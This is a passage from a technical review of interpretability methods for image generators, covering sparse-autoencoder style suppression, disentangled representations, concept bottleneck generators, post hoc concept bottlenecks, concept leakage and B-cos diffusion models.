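| Nitro, JumpReLU, mean-centred (selected) | 44.0 | 1.2 | 94.9 |
| Nitro, JumpReLU, LayerNorm | 86.0 | 50.7 | 50.8 |

In the selected dictionaries, the wrong feature had almost no effect, since the classifier misjudged about as many of the untouched pictures (about 3.5 and 1.2 per cent), so the choice of feature clearly matters. The other two dictionaries show why this control is necessary. Their suppression was much higher, at nearly 90 per cent, but the wrong feature also removed the style half the time, and many other styles disappeared too.

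Results for the selected dictionaries varied widely around their averages. On SANA-Sprint, a single feature removed mosaic, pencil drawing and Van Gogh in every picture, but neon lines in only 2.5 per cent. On Nitro, a single feature removed neon lines in 90 per cent of pictures and mosaic in 32.5 per cent. Brushwork or mosaic patterns were still visible in some pictures that the classifier no longer assigned to the style. Xu and colleagues selected the dictionaries using the same pictures for which they report results, so new prompts would probably give somewhat lower figures.

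### Would a retrained autoencoder find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random weights. If that applies to image generators, a statement such as "feature 4867 is the nudity feature" is true only of one trained SAE, not of the generator in general. Anyone who retrains the SAE would have to search for the feature again.

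Xu and colleagues trained each of their 150 SAEs once. Their margins of error cover variation across three image-generation seeds, not across training runs, so they can't show how stable the dictionaries are. The procedure may be more stable than the features. The 15 dictionaries on SANA-Sprint were trained with quite different methods, yet with contrastive retrieval their gains all lay between 25.6 and 33.4. A new dictionary would probably also contain something usable for many requests. Retraining a few dictionaries from new seeds and repeating the benchmark would test this, and comparing the retrieved directions would show whether the same features had returned.

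In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) avoid the search by deciding in advance what each part of the dictionary means. They work on the prompt embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Every listed concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", has its own block of ten numbers, which are all zero for prompts without that concept. Training learns the blocks and the decoder together from about 1,500 prompts. To edit a picture, one swaps or clears a block and decodes the result into a new prompt embedding.

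El Harzli and colleagues left certain combinations out of the training prompts, including some scenes with a blond, blue-eyed character, and produced them afterwards by swapping the hair colour. They inspected more than 50 images and judged that the swap worked in all of them. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes alter other parts of the picture. A fixed list also covers only the concepts that someone thought to include. Because the edit acts on the prompt embedding, it should be compared with typing "blond" in the prompt, but they do not report this comparison.

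## Does interpretability built into the architecture do better?

A dictionary fitted to a trained generator can describe its activations well and still be a poor way to control it. An alternative is to train the generator so that every picture passes through a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" or "blond hair". Changing a concept in that layer should then change the picture, and nobody would have to search for the concept because the designers chose its place before training.

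Building named units into a generator only works if each unit represents the property it is named for and the rest of the generator can't get the same information another way. Early designs were meant to represent different properties in separate units, without naming the units.

### Separate dials without labels

A disentangled representation gives each property of a picture its own number, so changing the size of a lime, for example, changes only one number. InfoGAN, a well-known design by Chen and colleagues (2016), aims for this without labels. It gives a GAN a few extra input numbers and trains another network to recover them from the finished picture, which encourages the generator to give each number a visible effect.

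The β-VAE, by Higgins and colleagues (2017), is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses a picture x into a few numbers z, with some uncertainty, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder's output q for departing from a standard distribution p in which all the numbers are independent. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. A larger β reduces how much information z can carry, which should push the model to use each number for a separate feature. Someone then varies each number, looks at the resulting pictures and names the feature it controls.

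### Why pictures alone can't identify the dials

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can be relied on to find the right dials from pictures alone. Suppose that pictures of limes vary in size s and yellowness y, which are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Now define two other dials:

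a = (s + y) / √2 and b = (s − y) / √2

The dials a and b are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a generator with these dials can produce exactly the same pictures as one with s and y, equally often. But turning a up by 1 raises both size and yellowness by about 0.71. Because the pictures are the same, we can't tell from them which pair of dials is the right one.

The proof extends this to any number of independent properties, whatever their distributions. Stretching each property until it follows the same bell curve makes the cloud of possible values round. Rotating a round cloud leaves it unchanged but mixes all the properties. Undoing the stretching then restores the original distribution, but every new dial now depends on every old one. Infinitely many rotations have this effect.

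The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that a model may naturally favour the right solution, but only with either some supervision or assumptions that suit both the model and the data. The sparsity of a sparse autoencoder is one such assumption. Captions are a form of supervision, so the theorem doesn't cover text-to-image generators trained on them.

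To see how much such assumptions helped, Locatello and colleagues trained over 12,000 models on seven collections of simple pictures, using the β-VAE and five related methods. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, models with a bad setting often scored higher than models with a good one.

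They also found no reliable way to identify a good run without labels. Settings that had worked on one dataset did at least as well as randomly chosen settings on another in 59.3 per cent of trials, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. If researchers need labels to choose a good model, they might as well use them in training.

### A generator with named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) adds a concept layer to the generator and trains the two together on pictures that people have annotated with concepts such as "smiling".

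The part of the generator before the layer produces an activation h. From h, the layer computes two vectors for each concept i, w⁺ for its presence and w⁻ for its absence, and estimates the probability ĉ that the concept is present. It passes on the mixture

w_i = ĉ · w⁺ + (1 − ĉ) · w⁻

If the probability of "smiling" is 0.9, the rest of the generator receives a mix of 90% the smiling vector and 10% the other vector. To get a straight face, a user sets the probability to 0 and regenerates the picture.

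A list of concepts can't describe everything in a face, so the layer also has an unnamed channel, a further vector u for whatever the list omits. Training minimises

L = L_task + α · L_concept + γ · L_orth

L_task is the generator's usual training loss, which keeps the pictures realistic. L_concept compares each ĉ with the annotation c, using the cross-entropy −c log ĉ − (1 − c) log(1 − ĉ), so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss. L_orth is the average absolute cosine similarity between u and the named vectors. It is meant to stop the unnamed channel from repeating information already in the named concepts. The weights α and γ set how much the two extra losses matter.

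In a GAN, the concept layer supplies the generator's input, and in a VAE it is the first layer of the decoder. In a diffusion model, it comes after the middle block of the U-Net, so some information about the picture can bypass the named concepts unless the designers remove the skip connections. The argument for building interpretability into the architecture is therefore weaker for diffusion models than for GANs.

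### How often does changing the concept change the picture?

Ismail and colleagues measured steerability using the CelebA portraits and CUB, a set of bird photographs. For each concept, they collected 1,000 generated pictures in which a separate classifier did not detect it, switched the concept on, generated the pictures again, and counted how often the classifier detected it. The table gives success rates in per cent. The comparison models receive the concepts as an extra input, which is the usual way to condition a generator.

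| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, usual conditioning (ACGAN) | 18.5 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| GAN, concept layer | 21.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| Diffusion, classifier-free guidance | 2.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Diffusion, concept layer | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| VAE, usual conditioning | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| VAE, concept layer | 10.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |

The concept layer beats the usual conditioning in every row and does almost as well with 40 concepts as with 8. But even the best version fails about three times out of four, a poor result for a design in which changing the concept was supposed to change the picture.

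The results also vary a lot between concepts. Switching on "male" worked in 53.7 per cent of the GAN's pictures, but "mouth open" worked in only 8.2 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent for ACGAN. When the test changed five attributes at once, ACGAN led by 55.0 to 36.0 per cent. The comparison models may also be weak. Ordinary text-to-image generators rely on classifier-free guidance to follow their prompts, so its success rate of below 8 per cent is surprising.

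A more basic problem is that steerability doesn't penalise an edit for changing the person in the picture. The eight face concepts were the most balanced in the dataset, so close to half the faces have each one. If the generator reproduces those proportions, discarding the picture and generating a random new one would produce the concept nearly half the time, a far higher score than any in the table. A useful test would also measure how much of the original face remains.

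Adding the layer had almost no effect on image quality. On CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels, FID went from 9.0 to 9.1 for StyleGAN2 (a high-quality GAN), from 9.1 to 9.3 for the diffusion model and from 8.4 to 8.2 for the VAE. Oddly, the plain VAE beat StyleGAN2, even though VAEs usually produce blurry pictures, but the comparisons within each type are encouraging. When Ismail and colleagues removed the unnamed channel from the GAN, FID rose to 44.1. Much of the pictures' realism evidently depends on that channel.

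A unit's name is also only as accurate as the labels used to train it. In one experiment, Ismail and colleagues swapped the labels for Van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade in the training data. Switching on the "Thomas Kinkade" unit then produced pictures in Van Gogh's style. But the concept layer helped them trace the mistake to the data, which is harder with an ordinary generator because it has no list of concepts to inspect.

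### Adding the bottleneck afterwards

*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the heavy computation of training a generator from scratch. It splits a trained generator at an intermediate layer, freezes both halves, and inserts a concept-bottleneck autoencoder (CB-AE) between them. The encoder turns the activation w into 40 unnamed numbers and scores for the named concepts. The decoder turns these back into an activation w′, from which the second half of the generator draws the picture.

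Training the CB-AE has three goals:

1. The new activation w′ should be close to w, and the picture drawn from it should look like the original.
2. The concept scores should agree with a separate classifier that labels the generated picture.
3. After a swap of two scores, such as those for "smiling" and "not smiling", the classifier should find the new value in the picture and the old values for all other named concepts. The encoder should also give this answer when it reads the changed activation.

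The generator makes the training pictures, so this stage needs no real photographs. A user can steer by swapping scores in the same way. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a search that leaves out the decoder. It looks for a small change δ, with no entry larger than 0.1, that makes the encoder predict the desired concept from w + δ. The generator then draws the picture from w + δ.

Their second method, the concept controller, keeps only a network that predicts concepts from w, and uses this search to steer. The search is based on attacks that fool classifiers, so it could easily find a change that fools the predictor without affecting the picture. The steerability test guards against this by having a different classifier judge the finished picture.

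The figures below show steerability in per cent. DDPM is a standard diffusion model, and CelebA-HQ is a higher-resolution set of celebrity portraits. Ismail and colleagues published the figures for built-in interpretability.

| Generator and data | Built-in layer | CB-AE, swapped scores | CB-AE, search | Controller, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, CelebA | 25.6 | 47.3 | 61.1 | 51.1 |
| DDPM, CelebA | 13.8 | 23.7 | 38.1 | 41.5 |
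| GAN, CUB | 21.3 | 20.9 | 46.0 | 48.9 |
| DDPM, CUB | 14.8 | 25.6 | 36.9 | 44.5 |
| StyleGAN2, CelebA-HQ | – | 40.3 | 61.7 | 68.0 |

Kulkarni and colleagues report an average improvement of about 25 percentage points, with training 4 to 15 times faster. They also measured concept accuracy, the agreement between the predicted concepts and a classifier's labels, which ranged from 72 to 90 per cent across the generators and datasets.

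### Is the comparison fair?

The post hoc methods steer clearly better than the built-in layer does in its published results. But this doesn't show that adding a bottleneck after training is better than building it in, because several other things also differ.

Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier results from the released code, so they copied the published numbers, which come from different trained generators and a different test. In that test, Ismail and colleagues only switched concepts on, while the newer average also includes switching them off. Both studies published GAN figures for five face attributes. Among these, swapping scores in the CB-AE raised "mouth open" from 8.2 to 51.3 per cent but lowered "male" from 53.7 to 35.0. Only the CB-AE with search improved on all five.

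The training goals also differ. The CB-AE's third goal directly rewards successful interventions, which is close to what the steerability test measures, while the built-in layer has no such loss. One could add this loss to a generator trained from scratch, and could also run the search on a built-in layer, since that layer also predicts concepts. On birds, the GAN with swapped scores did no better than the built-in version, so the whole improvement there came from the search.

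The method needs more labels than the headline suggests, because the main results rely on concept classifiers trained on labelled photographs. When CLIP, which needs only the names of the concepts, was used as the classifier, steerability on StyleGAN2 fell from 40.3 to 20.6 per cent for swapped scores and from 61.7 to 29.2 per cent for the search. Adding 128 labelled photographs raised steerability to 38.7 per cent for the search but barely improved it for swapped scores.

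The random-picture problem is also easier to see in this version of the test. A random new face is smiling with probability p and not smiling with probability 1 − p, so generating one would succeed in exactly half of cases, averaged over both targets, however common smiling is. Many of the scores in the table are below one half. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that steerability doesn't detect unwanted changes, such as a new hair colour on a face that should only have started to smile.

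Their user study doesn't fill this gap, because it did not include pictures from the built-in method or ask whether the person still looked the same. It does support using the classifier as a judge for two concepts, smiling and "female". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw ten pictures at a time and clicked on those that showed a given concept. There were about 100 pictures per concept and method, and three people judged each set. When the CB-AE with swapped scores steered pictures towards a smile, the workers found one in 77.3 per cent of them and the classifier in 65.9 per cent. For "female", the figures were 17.7 and 17.0 per cent.

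The post hoc methods save training time for someone who already has a generator. For StyleGAN2, Kulkarni and colleagues list 50 hours on a V100 graphics card for the built-in approach, 14 for the CB-AE and 6 for the controller. For the diffusion model, the figures are 240, 29.5 and 8.3 hours. But the post hoc figures leave out the time needed to train the original generator. A developer without one would have to train that too, so building the layer in might well take less time overall.

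### How concepts leak

Leakage means that a concept's representation contains information that doesn't belong there, or that information about the concept also travels through the model by another route. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls it the most fundamental drawback of learning concepts from labels. Most research on leakage concerns classifiers. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell men from women, whose unit for "young" also responds to the name of a basketball team because the name helps the classifier identify men. The unit may label young people correctly and still represent something other than "young".

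One proposed remedy in the survey is to add unlabelled concepts, so that the named ones don't have to encode everything else. In a generator, however, the unnamed channel can itself leak information about the named concepts. Suppose the named vector is (1, 0) for a smiling face and (−1, 0) for a serious one, while the unnamed vector is (0, 1) for the smiling face and (0, −1) for the serious one. The two vectors are always at right angles, so L_orth is zero, its best possible value, even though the unnamed vector fully reveals whether the face is smiling. If a user switches the named concept off, the generator receives (−1, 0) together with (0, 1), a combination that never occurred in training, and it may well still draw the smile.

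A concept's vector can also contain information about other concepts. The built-in layer computes new w⁺ and w⁻ from h for every picture, so even with ĉ set to 1, the vector for "wearing lipstick" can contain information about the person's sex or hair. The training data make this more likely, since most people wearing lipstick in celebrity portraits are women. A generator might then draw a feminine face when the user asked only for lipstick.

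Ismail and colleagues list leakage as a limitation of their method but do not measure it. Leaving out L_orth reduced the GAN's steerability from 25.6 to 19.9 per cent, which suggests that the loss prevents some leakage. Leaving out the unnamed channel altogether reduced it to 16.5 per cent. This is weak evidence against leakage through the channel, because without it the named vectors had to represent the whole face, and the pictures were so much worse that the classifier may have been less accurate on them.

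Debole and colleagues measure leakage in classifiers by comparing two predictors of the label. One receives the true values of the concepts least related to the label, and the other receives the model's estimates of the same concepts. If the estimates predict the label better than the true values do, they must contain extra information about it. In a generator, one could similarly try to predict "smiling" from the unnamed channel.

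As with post hoc methods, finding out whether the generator uses that information takes a causal test. One could generate a smiling and a serious face, swap only their unnamed channels, and regenerate both. If the smile moves with the unnamed channels, the named concept doesn't control it. Repeating this over many seeds would show how often it happens. One should also switch on each named concept in turn, record how all the others change, and compare the result with that of a random change of the same size.

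The CB-AE has a narrower bottleneck than the built-in layer, with only a few scores per concept and 40 unnamed numbers. Its third training goal discourages changes to other named concepts, but not to properties outside the list. Kulkarni and colleagues found that pushing a concept beyond its normal range sometimes changed hair or skin colour.

In diffusion models, the CB-AE is also active for only part of the process. Kulkarni and colleagues switch it on below noise level 400 of 1,000, because concepts are hard to recognise in noisier pictures. By then, the frozen generator has determined much of the layout.

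### What each approach needs

The main differences are below. Times are hours on one V100 for StyleGAN2.

| | Built-in layer | CB-AE | Concept controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most concepts with a measured success rate | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Labels | Annotated training pictures | A concept classifier, or CLIP with weaker control | Same as CB-AE |
| FID without and with the method | 9.0 and 9.1 (CelebA) | 7.7 and 9.5 (CelebA-HQ) | 7.7 and 7.7 after steering (CelebA-HQ) |
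| Training time | 50, including the generator | 14 extra | 6 extra |
| Types of generator | GANs, VAEs, diffusion | GANs, diffusion | GANs, diffusion |

The FID values come from different datasets, so only the change within each column is informative. The built-in layer barely reduces quality, whereas sending every picture through the CB-AE reduces it noticeably. The controller avoids this loss because it leaves the generator as it was and changes only the activation. For the same reason, its list of concepts doesn't explain how the generator produced an ordinary picture, and Kulkarni and colleagues don't describe the controller as an interpretable model.

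At least for faces, the built-in layer doesn't need a fully labelled training set. A GAN with the layer was just as steerable when only about 20 per cent of its training pictures had annotations. The limited list of concepts is a bigger obstacle than the labels, because a user who wants to add a concept after training has to retrain the generator, or at least the CB-AE. With sliders or average steering directions, the same user writes a few prompts. The unnamed numbers may help a little, since Kulkarni and colleagues looked at the pictures that most activated some of them and found earrings and sunglasses, which were not on the list.

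Neither approach has been tested very widely. Most of the measured results are for generators of faces or birds that take no written prompt, so they can't show whether control carries over to new wordings. Ismail and colleagues also trained a 256 by 256 pixel diffusion model on captioned web pictures with 155 concepts, covering artistic styles, famous people and fictional characters. They show examples of changed styles but give no success rates. Neither study tests whether the bottleneck still matches its concepts after further training. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include a concept loss term, so even a built-in layer could gradually stop matching them.

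### Built-in designs for written prompts

No generator with a built-in concept layer seems to handle open-ended prompts at the scale of Stable Diffusion or FLUX, although an unpublished or little-known one may exist. Research on the idea has continued in other fields. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026), for instance, discusses both the built-in layer and the concept controller for generating molecules.

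The nearest design for text-to-image generation comes from Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*. It explains which words contributed to a picture but has no named concepts for a user to change. An ordinary unit in a neural network computes w·x + b. A B-cos unit computes

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (ŵ·x)

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1 and B is greater than 1. The output is large only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. Because there is no added constant b, the whole network's effect on a given input amounts to multiplying that input by a single matrix W(x). One can then divide the output among the prompt's tokens by simple arithmetic, instead of estimating each token's share afterwards.

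Bernold and colleagues rebuilt the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from such units. They fed it each token's own vector, without the information about neighbouring words that CLIP normally adds, so that an effect of "green" can't be attributed to "penguin". They trained it on 100,000 captioned pictures of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels, and the researchers acknowledge that they are worse than those of the ordinary design.

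After a correction for brightness, the token contributions for "a penguin with green hat" added up to almost the same picture as the generator had produced. Across the dataset, "flamingo" received 27.8 per cent of the credit on average and "a" received 3.0 per cent. When the generator failed to draw the shark in one prompt, "shark" received 0.18 per cent. A low share could be a useful warning that something is missing, but this failure was easy to catch because sharks were not among the five objects in the training set.

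The arithmetic is nearly exact, but like a heat map, a share of 17 per cent for "penguin" doesn't show what the picture would look like without that word. The matrix W(x) depends on the prompt, so removing a word would change the contributions of all the others.

Language models offer some evidence that named concepts can work at a much larger scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with a built-in concept layer from the company Guide Labs. Two of its developers also worked on the image generators with built-in interpretability. An automatic annotator labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as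 much computation, and that the loss in performance from the layer does not grow with scale. These are the developers' own measurements, and they cover text, not images.

A comparable image generator would need automatic labels for a very large number of pictures, probably from vision-language models. Debole and colleagues tested such labels in image classifiers on three datasets and found that they could differ considerably from human annotators' labels. Accurate concept predictions also did not guarantee good results on the study's other measures of concept quality, including leakage. Automatic labelling could quickly produce a very long list of concepts, but people would still have to check the labels and test whether each concept controls what its name suggests.
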